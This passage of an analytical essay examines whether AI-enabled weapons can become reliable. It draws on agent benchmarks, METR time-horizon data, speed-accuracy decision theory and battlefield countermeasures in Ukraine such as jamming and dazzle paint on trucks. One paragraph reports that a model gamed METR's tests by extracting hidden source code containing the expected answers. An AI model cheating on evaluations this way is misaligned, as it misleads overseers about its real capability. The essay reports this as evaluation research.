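- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

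The agents worked on 165 research and reasoning tasks from a test called GAIA and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the software tools fail.

Their consistency score shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's probability of success, so the score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while another has an 80% chance of solving each task. Both are 80% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36.

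Whether a weapon's errors are predictable could decide whether a commander can use it safely. A crew can work around a drone that always confuses fire engines with army lorries, but it can't safely send a drone anywhere if the drone misidentifies one vehicle in five at random.

The overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task still often failed when they repeated it. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would be right overall, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

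Some results were more encouraging. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most models already scored close to the maximum for coping with tool failures and changed data formats. Those two scores had little room to rise, which makes the slow growth of the overall score look somewhat worse than it is. The study also covered only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, ranks software tasks by how long they take a human expert, then estimates the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success. A model with an 80% horizon of one hour should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert an hour. The model may finish much sooner, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

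Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. They include these:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon but grew about as fast, nearly quadrupling between the first and last of these models. The estimates are very uncertain, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. Still, METR finds similar trends at both success rates and expects the same at higher ones.

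A commander would want a success rate well above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Its method does allow a rough extrapolation. METR fits a logistic curve, on which the odds of success fall steadily as the logarithm of task length rises. If k is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon, then:

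99% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ k^3.3

The exponent is ln 99 / ln 4 because the odds of success are 99 to 1 at 99% and 4 to 1 at 80%. For Mythos Preview, k is about 5.6, which gives a 99% horizon of three or four minutes. For Opus 4.6, k is about 10, which gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds.

The same curve gives a rough rate of improvement. Metavert puts the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 129 days. If that continued and k stayed the same, models would need between two and three years to go from 80% to 99% success on tasks of a given length. This would be fast progress by the standards of most military equipment.

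The extrapolation may be too simple. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming a straight-line relationship and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. The 99% estimate for Mythos Preview falls within that range, where shortening a task would therefore add little reliability. The overall growth rate looks more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of more than two.

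METR's results and those of Rabanser and colleagues are compatible. Models are failing less often on tasks of a given length, but their remaining failures are still hard to predict. The reliability objection covers both the number of errors and their predictability, and on this evidence AI is improving faster on the number.

Recent models have also become harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR considered neither figure robust. A weapon that passed its tests in a way its designers never intended would also look reliable, and its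 faults would appear only in use.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, used longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a computer can check the answer.

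Data from inside AI companies show a similar unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents perform in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

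Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data undermine forecasts based on METR's chart. He compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with a figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's real work, which is 133 times shorter. He reconstructed the extrapolation himself from another index, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible, an objection he discusses. But METR also finds that agents do worse on messy tasks, and worse when people grade the whole result than when an automatic check does. Reliability on well-defined tasks is therefore a poor guide to reliability on messier ones.

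Weapons may benefit from this progress more slowly. The models in these studies are large and run in data centres, while CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets to run on cheap chips. One company's guidance module, including its camera, costs $50 to $100. Rabanser and colleagues also left deliberate attacks out of their tests, but a drone on a battlefield has to withstand them.

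## Would a better machine still have to trade speed against accuracy?

DASH-3 compared planning software with human crews, so it did not show whether the same software would have done better with more time. Mathematicians largely settled that question in the 1940s for decisions based on noisy evidence that arrives gradually. More time improves accuracy for both weak and strong decision-makers, although strong ones need much less extra time for the same improvement.

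### Evidence, a running total and a threshold

Suppose the truck-hunting drone is watching a vehicle that is equally likely to be military or civilian. Its software labels one image after another, and each label independently has a three-in-four chance of being right. The software adds one to a running total for each "military" label, subtracts one for each "civilian" label, and decides when the total hits a threshold in either direction.

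With a threshold of two, the software needs 3.2 images on average and is wrong 10% of the time. A threshold of three takes 5.6 images and lowers the error rate to 3.6%, and a threshold of four takes 7.8 images and lowers it to 1.2%. Each step adds a little over two images and removes about two-thirds of the remaining errors.

Statisticians call this procedure the sequential probability ratio test. Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War, after a navy captain objected that weapons tests used thousands of rounds when a good officer could see the result after a few hundred. In its general form, each image adds ln(p₁/p₀) to the total, where p₁ is the probability of getting that image from a military vehicle and p₀ is the probability of getting it from a civilian one. A sharp picture of a gun barrel therefore changes the total much more than a blurred one does.

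In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no method with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's sequential test (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, 2006). Better software can bring the drone closer to this limit, but the drone would need better evidence to go beyond it.

Rare targets make the wait longer. On a road where 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile, the total has to start well below zero. If the army wants no more than 1 flag in 20 to be wrong, the "military" labels have to outnumber the "civilian" ones by seven, and it takes about 14 images of a real army truck to reach that lead.

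### What a stronger signal changes

When evidence arrives almost continuously, the total drifts towards the right answer while noise jolts it up and down. This is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick choices by people and animals. Bogacz and colleagues give one equation for its error rate and another for its mean decision time, and the two combine into:

T = (1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e) / (d²/2)

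Here T is the mean decision time and e is the error rate. The signal strength, d, is the gap between the average evidence per unit of time from the two kinds of vehicle, divided by the size of the noise.

The formula divides a distance by a speed. To keep the error rate down to e, the designer must set the thresholds a distance of ln((1 − e)/e) from the start. The total moves towards the correct threshold at an average speed of d²/2. The factor (1 − 2e) corrects for decisions that end at the wrong threshold.

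| Error rate | Mean decision time, d = 1 | Mean decision time, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 13.8 | 3.4 |

Suppose the weaker decision-maker is a soldier and the stronger one is a machine. If the soldier accepts 5% errors and the machine accepts 1%, the machine is more than twice as fast and makes a fifth of the mistakes. But the machine still needs about 50% more time to cut its error rate from 1% to 0.1%, the same proportional increase as the soldier. That proportion doesn't depend on d, so no improvement in the signal will remove the trade-off.

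The extra time needed for greater accuracy does fall quickly as d rises, because each doubling of d divides every time in the table by four. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% takes the soldier 4.8 more units of time and the machine 1.2 more.

The model is a simplification. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* reports that people, monkeys, rodents and even insects trade speed for accuracy, but it also finds behaviour that the standard version of the model does not predict correctly. One standard refinement lets the signal strength vary from case to case, since one truck may be in the open and the next under trees. Bogacz and colleagues note that most errors then come from the cases with a weak signal, which also tend to take longest. The average decision time can therefore look acceptable even when difficult vehicles take much longer.

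### When the evidence points the wrong way

So far the evidence has contained only random errors. Suppose instead that the vehicle is a plywood decoy built to look like a rocket launcher, and that three labels in four are "military". Raising the threshold from two to four then increases the chance that the software attacks the decoy from 90% to 98.8%.

The same thing happens in the drift-diffusion model. Reversing the direction of the drift turns an error rate of e into 1 − e, so a threshold meant to allow an error rate of 1% produces an error rate of 99%. A stricter threshold makes the wrong decision more likely and also makes the software look more confident.

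Most battlefields would mix honest and deceptive evidence. If one object in ten gives reversed evidence of the same strength, the overall error rate is 10% + 0.8e. Thresholds designed for error rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1% then give 14%, 10.8% and 10.1%. At d = 1, moving from the 1% threshold to the 0.1% threshold adds nearly five units of time and lowers the overall error rate by less than one percentage point. The machine's speed–accuracy curve is now almost flat, which fits the second reading of "ending the trade-off", but the error rate remains above 10%.

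Waiting can still help if it brings a different kind of evidence. A heat sensor might show that the launcher has no warm engine, or a side view might show that it is two centimetres thick. If the new readings move the total towards the truth faster than the camera moves it away, a stricter threshold lowers the error rate again. A commander deciding whether to let a drone circle for another ten seconds therefore needs to know what new kind of evidence it could collect in that time.

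### Do AI models have such a curve?

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much, so researchers can test the same model at several speeds. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gaia2* with OpenAI's GPT-5, on tasks in a simulated smartphone such as updating contacts or finding where most of a user's friends live. The simulated clock kept running while the model worked.

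| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Multi-step actions completed | Searches completed | Time-limited tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 26.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% |

One time-limited task was to message colleagues and order a cab if nobody replied within three minutes. GPT-5 on the high setting failed all the time-limited tasks. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time it spent generating text, it completed 34.4% of them, so lateness caused many of its failures.

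GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models are far more accurate, but they have the same problem when events move quickly. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tested models on eight simulated streams of events. In one, software had to pause a call recorder whenever a customer read out card details. Each answer stayed in force until the next one replaced it. The score was the share of time the current answer was right, averaged over streams that updated at intervals ranging from half a second to eight seconds.

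GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest reasoning setting, gave the right answer 99.9% of the time when delay was ignored. With delay counted, it scored 49.5%, because it typically took 2.35 seconds to respond and the right answer had often changed by then. Jev, a much cruder commercial model, was right only 62.4% of the time when delay was ignored, but it responded in 0.23 seconds and scored 58.5% with delay counted.

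When updates slowed to one every eight seconds, the order reversed, with Astra scoring 87.5% and Jev 61.6%. By Lin and Wang's formula, a perfect judge with a delay of L seconds could score at most 1 − KL/H, where H is the total time in seconds and K is the number of stretches during which the right answer stays the same, provided every stretch is longer than the delay. Over two minutes with 20 such stretches, a perfect judge with a two-second delay is right only two-thirds of the time.

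Turning off reasoning altogether made both models faster, but it raised the timed score only of the one that stayed reasonably accurate. GPT-5.6 Terra responded 0.77 seconds sooner, and its timed score rose from 52.1% to 55.5% even though its untimed accuracy fell from 95.8% to 81.9%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna saved more time but lost more than half its untimed accuracy, and its timed score fell from 45.5% to 30.9%.

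The best results came from pairing a fast model, which answered at once, with a slower one that corrected it. The best pair, Perplexity Decider with Astra, scored 69.5%. A later correction helps with a call recorder because someone can start or stop it again, but it can't undo a drone strike on the wrong vehicle. A weapon would therefore get this benefit only for decisions it can reverse, such as which way to fly.

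Some published curves also exaggerate the benefit of extra time. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined a method that sets a model's reasoning time from outside and found that most of the apparent gain came from cutting the reasoning short at the low end. Half-finished answers are usually worse than finished ones, so this gain is little evidence that a model that has finished would benefit from continuing. But models that learned to reason for longer during training did beat their own earlier best, so interruption doesn't explain the whole curve.

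### When more thinking makes things worse

A language model that reasons for longer usually rereads the same text without receiving new evidence, so the drift-diffusion model describes it only loosely. Extra reasoning generally improves accuracy and can make models harder to fool. However, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks built so that extra reasoning makes performance worse.

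In the simplest test, the researchers told a model that it had an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but 85–90% when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements. OpenAI's o3 held up better, and models showed no such drop on standard arithmetic tests, so the problem depends on both the model and the question.

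Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted grades poorly. Showing it examples of 8 or 16 real students, including their grades, largely corrected this. The new information helped, much as a side view would with the plywood launcher, whereas more time with the old information had made the predictions worse.

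These models are more than a year old, and their successors may be less easily distracted. For weapons, the result mainly means that whoever sets the time limit can't assume the longest setting is the most accurate, and has to measure how accuracy changes with time.

### Small computers have a worse curve

Astra and GPT-5 run in data centres, but a drone that has lost its radio link has only the cheap chip it carries. Designers can shrink a model to fit that chip, but this makes it less accurate. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that storing a language model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 can double its speed with almost no loss of quality. Using 4 bits can make the model up to four times as fast, but often makes its quality much worse.

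Lin and Wang also ran several smaller models on a single workstation graphics card. With no time limit, Kev-27B was right 72.6% of the time and the smaller Kev-4B was right 22.1% of the time. A workstation card is far more powerful than any processor on a cheap drone.

These tests all used language models, so they are not direct evidence about drones. Software that only has to recognise vehicles can be much smaller and can process an image in a fraction of a second. Small models are also improving, partly because developers can train them to imitate large ones. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) reports that this technique keeps much of their accuracy. The curve for onboard machines will probably keep rising but stay some way below the curve for the best machines in data centres.

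### If the prize goes to whoever acts first

In a fight, the other side can use the time a careful decision takes. Suppose two drone crews are hunting each other's launch sites and the first accurate strike wins. Both crews have a signal strength of 1, accept 1% errors, and always take the average decision time in the table. They both strike at 9.0 time units, and if chance settles the ties, each wins about half the time.

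If one crew relaxes its threshold to allow 5% errors, it decides after 5.3 units, always strikes first and wins 95% of the time. The other crew can do the same, and then each wins about half the time again, but both hit the wrong place five times as often as before.

Better machines don't remove this temptation if both sides get them. Doubling d to 2 cuts all the times to a quarter, but a crew that allows 5% errors still decides at 1.3, before a crew that allows 1% and decides at 2.3. If only one side has much better technology, it can be more careful and still decide first, at least until its opponent catches up. For example, a crew with d = 2 could allow only 0.1% errors and decide at 3.4, while a rival still at d = 1 decides at 5.3.

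The duel exaggerates the pressure, because its only penalty for a mistake is losing the first shot. A real crew that made a mistake would also waste a weapon, and might reveal its position or kill its own troops. Frazier and Yu's *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* proves that when a deadline may arrive at any moment, the best policy is to demand less and less evidence as time passes. An enemy who might fire first is roughly this kind of deadline, although the paper's deadlines are random and don't react to what the decision-maker does.

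Their proof assumes that missing the deadline is at least half as bad as making a wrong decision. If a mistake is much worse than being late, it can be better to let the deadline pass than to guess. How hasty a weapon should be therefore depends on who is judging the harm. An army that thinks mainly about its own losses may rate a late shot as nearly as bad as a wrong one, but people in a civilian van would consider the wrong shot much worse.

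Experiments with competing AI models show the same pull towards speed. In *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), language models competed in betting games, and larger reasoning budgets were associated with higher winnings. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models fight each other in a simple wargame. With unlimited time for each turn, the reasoning version of Kimi K2 won all its matches, while the version without extended reasoning won 14%. In real time, faster models without extended reasoning often did better.

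Kang and colleagues compressed a small model step by step and had each version play the video game *Street Fighter* against the uncompressed original. The version that responded in 222 milliseconds won 72.5% of its matches, and the one that took 200 milliseconds won 80%. Further compression cut the response time to 178 milliseconds but damaged the model's play so badly that it won only 12.5%. Giving up some accuracy for speed helped the model win, but only up to a point.

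That point depended on the task. In a simulation of high-frequency share trading, a large model earned most when Kang and colleagues cut its response time from 801 to 713 milliseconds, and cutting it further to 623 halved the profit. A medium-sized model lost money, and speeding it up from 619 to 394 milliseconds made it lose more, because it made bad trades sooner. The simulation covered only two shares on one day, so the exact figures mean little. But the results suggest that competition creates the most pressure to sacrifice accuracy for speed where a mediocre action is nearly as good as an excellent one, as in *Street Fighter*, and less where a mistake harms the side that makes it.

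### When further haste gains nothing

Better machines could make the trade-off too small to matter, though they may not abolish it. In *Street Fighter*, a character can perform only about five actions a second, so a model that responds in much less than 200 milliseconds gains nothing from the extra speed. Bogacz and colleagues separate decision time from the time a person needs to sense the stimulus and move a hand. A weapon likewise needs time to aim, launch and fly, which a faster decision doesn't shorten.

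Suppose a drone's sensors and software are so good that its signal strength is 10 per second. According to the formula, it can reach a 1% error rate in 0.09 seconds and a 0.1% error rate in 0.14 seconds. If the flight to the target takes a minute, it would be foolish to accept ten times as many errors to save 0.05 seconds.

This can also remove the incentive to rush in the duel, even for a crew that cares only about winning. In an example where both crews have these drones, wind and distance make flight times vary with a standard deviation of five seconds. If both crews allow 0.1% errors, each wins half the time. If one crew allows 1% instead, it arrives first in 50.3% of duels rather than 50%, but its extra mistakes outweigh that gain, and it wins only 49.8%.

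A long flight also lets the drone keep collecting evidence on the way. It can set off on a quick first judgment and turn away if a closer view shows a school bus. This is the fast-and-slow pairing that did best in Lin and Wang's tests, and it works here because the drone can turn back at any point before the final dive. Designers would have to make sure that the drone can break off and that it keeps checking until the end.

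The reply is convincing when the signal is strong and the weapon takes much longer to arrive than to decide. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* similarly notes that a very clear signal needs little evidence for high accuracy. Its theory also recommends a quick guess when there is no signal, because in a laboratory that leaves more time for the next question, but a weapon with no useful evidence should hold fire.

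The argument that faster processing would end the trade-off is less convincing at close range. A ship's gun has only seconds to stop a missile, and two drones that meet over a trench may have less. The argument also fails when the delay comes from waiting for evidence, because a faster processor can't shorten that wait. If a man steps out of a doorway raising his arms, the useful evidence is what he does over the next two seconds.

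## How quickly do opponents undo gains in accuracy?

The strength of a drone's evidence depends partly on the enemy. Suppose Russian troops repaint their trucks, which cuts the drone's signal strength from 2 to 1. The drone then needs four times as long to keep its error rate at 1%. If it keeps deciding as quickly as before, its error rate rises to about 16%. Its makers can retrain the software on the new paint, but the Russians can then repaint the trucks again.

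Each side in a war changes its equipment and tactics in response to the other's, a cycle known as co-adaptation. This complicates the prediction that weapons will become more reliable as the technology improves, because opponents undo some of the gains. Three cases from the war in Ukraine show roughly how fast this happens. The clearest measurements are for a shell that contains no AI, and there are hardly any for the case that involves AI most directly.

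### Satellite-guided shells and bombs

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates. Ukrainian gunners fired it at guns and armoured vehicles roughly 24 to 39 kilometres away. In early 2023 more than half of the shells hit their targets, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post. The share fell below 10% over the next several months because Russian jammers were overwhelming the satellite signal, according to the same assessments.

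The assessments relied on hits that observers saw. According to the assessments, crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and many of those went unobserved, so the final success rate is uncertain. Still, poor counting alone is unlikely to explain such a steep fall.

Ukraine abandoned the shell before the end of 2023, and nobody had fixed it by then. Gunners had already mostly stopped using it, partly because each round needed slow calculations and programming. The United States stopped sending more after Ukraine reported the problem.

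The JDAM, a satellite-guided bomb dropped from aircraft, surprised the Russians when it arrived in February 2023, but within weeks jamming was making bombs miss by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a more resistant version in May. Russian forces then stepped up their jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Even so, it was above 60% for much of the year. Both weapons depended on the same satellites, but the JDAM stayed useful because its suppliers kept updating it to resist jamming.

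The effect of a countermeasure also depends on the target. Jamming can make the guided rockets fired by HIMARS, an American launcher, miss by 15 metres or more. That may not save an ammunition depot, but one Ukrainian official pointed out that a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge lands in the water if it is ten metres off. Ukrainian crews sometimes restored the rockets' accuracy by using drones to destroy the jammers before firing.

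Some weapons held up much better. Nearly 90% of GBU-39 bombs struck their targets, and Ukrainian officials said the British Storm Shadow missile was less vulnerable because it has two ways of navigating besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. But the GBU-39 arrived only in November 2023 and the assessments ended in April 2024, so Russian forces had at most about five months to find ways to counter it. The officials expected the weapons that still worked well to become much less effective within a year.

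The loss of a precise weapon also led Ukraine's command to ask its allies for M26 rockets, which have no guidance system to jam. These rockets scatter small bombs over a wide area, so they are more dangerous than the precise weapon to anyone living near the target.

Excalibur used satellite guidance, not AI, and could not recognise or choose a target, so its decline is not evidence of how quickly recognition software fails. But two of its problems also apply to that software. A test with a clear signal measured the shell's accuracy under a condition that the enemy could later remove. Every shell also relied on the same signal, so a jammer that worked against one worked against the rest, and copies of a recognition model share their weaknesses in much the same way.

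Jamming GPS and fooling recognition software also differ in important ways. A single jammer can affect every GPS weapon that passes through its cone of interference, whereas fooling a camera usually means altering each vehicle that might come into its view. A jammed shell lands in the wrong place, but fooled recognition software may also guide a weapon accurately into the wrong vehicle.

### Patriot interceptors and the Iskander missile

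Patriot batteries in Ukraine have a harder recognition task than the close-in guns on warships, because the Iskander-M, a Russian ballistic missile, changes course in flight and can release decoys. In 2025, reports suggested that Patriot was intercepting fewer Iskander-Ms, and several mentioned a software upgrade that helped the missile manoeuvre in its final seconds.

RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis from the London defence think tank, examines whether this is true and what could explain it. Ukraine's interception rate had never been high. From September 2022 to 24 October 2025, Russia fired 939 Iskanders and Kinzhals, a related missile launched from aircraft, and Ukraine intercepted 227 of them, or 24%. The figures for 2025 rise and then fall:

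| Period in 2025 | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to the start of summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1–24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

The first two rows include the KN-23, a similar North Korean missile.

Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries, so many of the missiles were probably heading for places that none of them protected. If Russia switched to undefended targets, the national interception rate would fall even if neither the missile nor Patriot had changed. RUSI therefore looked separately at places with a known Patriot launcher, such as Kyiv and Odesa. Defenders there stopped virtually every Iskander in some months and none in others. Their rate dropped to 15% over 2024 and recovered briefly in mid-2025, but the overall trend was downward.

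Ukraine also tended to stop most of the missiles in an attack or none of them, so the 37% average describes few individual attacks. In the summer of 2025 it intercepted nothing in 36 of 50 attacks (72%), while six engagements accounted for 52 of its 67 interceptions. Chance alone would not produce this pattern. If every missile had the same independent 37% chance of being intercepted, Ukraine would intercept nothing in 63% of attacks if each consisted of a single missile, and in a smaller share if attacks were larger.

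One of three explanations RUSI considers for the decline is that Russia now fires the Iskander on a steeper path. The missile comes down faster, which leaves defenders less time and lets it turn more sharply, because the available turning force rises with the square of its speed. The steeper path also shortens the missile's range, which fits Russia's recent focus on targets within 200 kilometres of territory it controls. However, Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor has worked against test targets much faster than an Iskander. The older PAC-2 GEM-T, which Ukraine also uses, may be more vulnerable.

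Better decoys are another possibility. The Iskander can carry six, and new software might help them send misleading signals to the small radar in the interceptor's nose. This would fit the reports of a software upgrade better than a steeper path would, because most missiles can already fly several kinds of path. RUSI found no concrete evidence for it beyond those reports.

It argues against the remaining explanation, that Russia is overwhelming the defences with large coordinated attacks. Ukraine has faced such attacks since the start of the war, and on some readings of the data its defences do better when more Iskanders arrive together.

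Each explanation calls for a different fix. Interceptors that turn harder would help against a steeper path, while decoys would call for software that better distinguishes them from missiles. Until the defenders know which problem they have, they may spend months solving the wrong one. RUSI expects changes to Patriot and then further Russian changes, but it does not identify a specific fix.

Opponents can adapt and undo a particular gain in accuracy, but reliability can still improve over a longer period. Patriot performed poorly against missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and engineers' work to fix it helped make defences against short-range ballistic missiles much better over the next three decades.

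### Striped trucks

In spring 2026 Ukraine began using the Hornet, an American-made attack drone, against Russian supply trucks far behind the front. Its software can pick out possible targets for an operator to confirm or change, and one operator can supervise several drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*.

By 30 May a Russian KamAZ truck had appeared in black and white stripes, according to a Defense Express account cited by Khomenko in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes two designs, one like a zebra's coat and one with leaf-like swirls, which covered even the wheels and tyres. If the paint was a response to the Hornet, as a Russian blogger suggested, the Russians took about three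 months at most to respond.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) that the paint might work because it pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the pictures the software learned from (Chapple, *Zebra Trucks*, 4 June).

He expected any one pattern to work only briefly, according to his own group's summary, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). Developers would have to retrain the software on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern, and developers would have to retrain the software again.

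The paint has weaknesses even before anyone retrains the software. A heat sensor can detect a warm engine whatever colour the truck is, though paint or covers that also hide heat would make this harder. Stripes also make a truck easier for a person watching the video to spot. Newdick therefore thinks the paint is meant to stop a drone that is searching on its own from noticing the truck, and is of little use once a human has seen the truck. He adds that developers could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

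That would make a fixed pattern worse than no pattern, but constantly changing patterns would be harder to deal with. Russia tried a similar trick in 2023 by laying tyres across the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the American command for the Middle East, later said that many recognition models have trouble identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick also cites Moore's concern that programmers could spend a lot of time on one disguise and gain very little once the next appeared. Developers would do better to find features that paint can't change. Laboratory research on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a recognition system err, examines how far training can achieve this.

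On 3 June Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, told the military channel Army TV that the paint would not hinder strikes "in any way", according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no hit rates, and a commander has an obvious reason to sound confident about an enemy countermeasure. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology programme, was more guarded, telling RFE/RL that Russia was "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukrainian developers were adapting their systems in response.

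Both accounts could be right. Brave1 also said that a human always authorises a strike, so even if the software had become worse at finding striped trucks, crews could still destroy them by doing more of the searching themselves. In that case Kolesnyk's confidence would be evidence that crews and software can cope together, but only weak evidence that a fully autonomous drone could.

Doubts about the paint have come from Russia as well as Ukraine. A Russian blogger thought it was unlikely to affect modern AI and said only combat would show whether it worked, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. None of these reports compares hit rates for striped and plain trucks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

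Later reports show that the disguises are changing but not whether they work. In July, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) repeated Humphreys's explanation and noted that human operators still flew most of the drones remotely. On 22 August, TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* (2026) reported that Russian troops were painting trucks orange instead of the usual blue. Its source, the Mariupol mayor's adviser Petro Andriushchenko, said the troops might be trying to confuse Ukrainian AI or might just have run out of blue paint.

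Other disguises could do more harm than stripes. In June the Atesh partisan movement said Russian troops near occupied Henichesk were repainting military vehicles blue, white and red to pass as civilian ones (Litnarovych, 2026, *Russian Forces Disguise Military Vehicles as Civilian Trucks Near Crimea Supply Routes*). Khomenko describes an army truck in Crimea convincingly disguised as a civilian dump truck (*Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones*).

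If the software ignores a striped truck, it only misses a target. But if developers retrain it to catch army trucks that look like dump trucks, it may start to flag real dump trucks. In the France 24 article, Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, raised a similar concern about the stripes, saying that software trained too hard on one pattern might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle.

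Even a small loss of this kind matters on a road where most vehicles are civilian. If 1 vehicle in 10 is hostile, a recogniser that correctly classifies 99% of both kinds is wrong about 8% of the time when it flags a vehicle as hostile. If retraining makes it flag 5% of civilian vehicles instead of 1%, that share rises to 31%. Retraining would have fully restored the army's hit rate against enemy trucks while making the drone far more dangerous to civilians.

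### What a faster response is worth

A simple model helps distinguish a weapon's accuracy when new from its average accuracy over repeated cycles of countermeasures and fixes. Suppose a weapon hits 70% of its targets when new and 20% once the enemy has countered it. The enemy takes four weeks to find a countermeasure, and the weapon's users then take eight weeks to restore its accuracy. Then the cycle repeats. These numbers are invented, but the delays of weeks or months are similar to those in the JDAM case.

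Over 12 weeks, the weapon spends four at 70% and eight at 20%, so it averages 37%. In general:

average = (aC + bR) / (C + R)

Here a is the weapon's hit rate before the opponent counters it, b is its hit rate once countered, C is the time the opponent needs to counter it, and R is the time its users need to respond.

| Change | Fresh hit rate | Countered hit rate | Weeks to counter | Weeks to respond | Average |
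|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 4 | 8 | 37% |
| More accurate when fresh | 90% | 20% | 4 | 8 | 43% |
| Faster response | 70% | 20% | 4 | 4 | 45% |
| Perfect when fresh | 100% | 20% | 4 | 8 | 47% |
| Less affected by the countermeasure | 70% | 40% | 4 | 8 | 50% |

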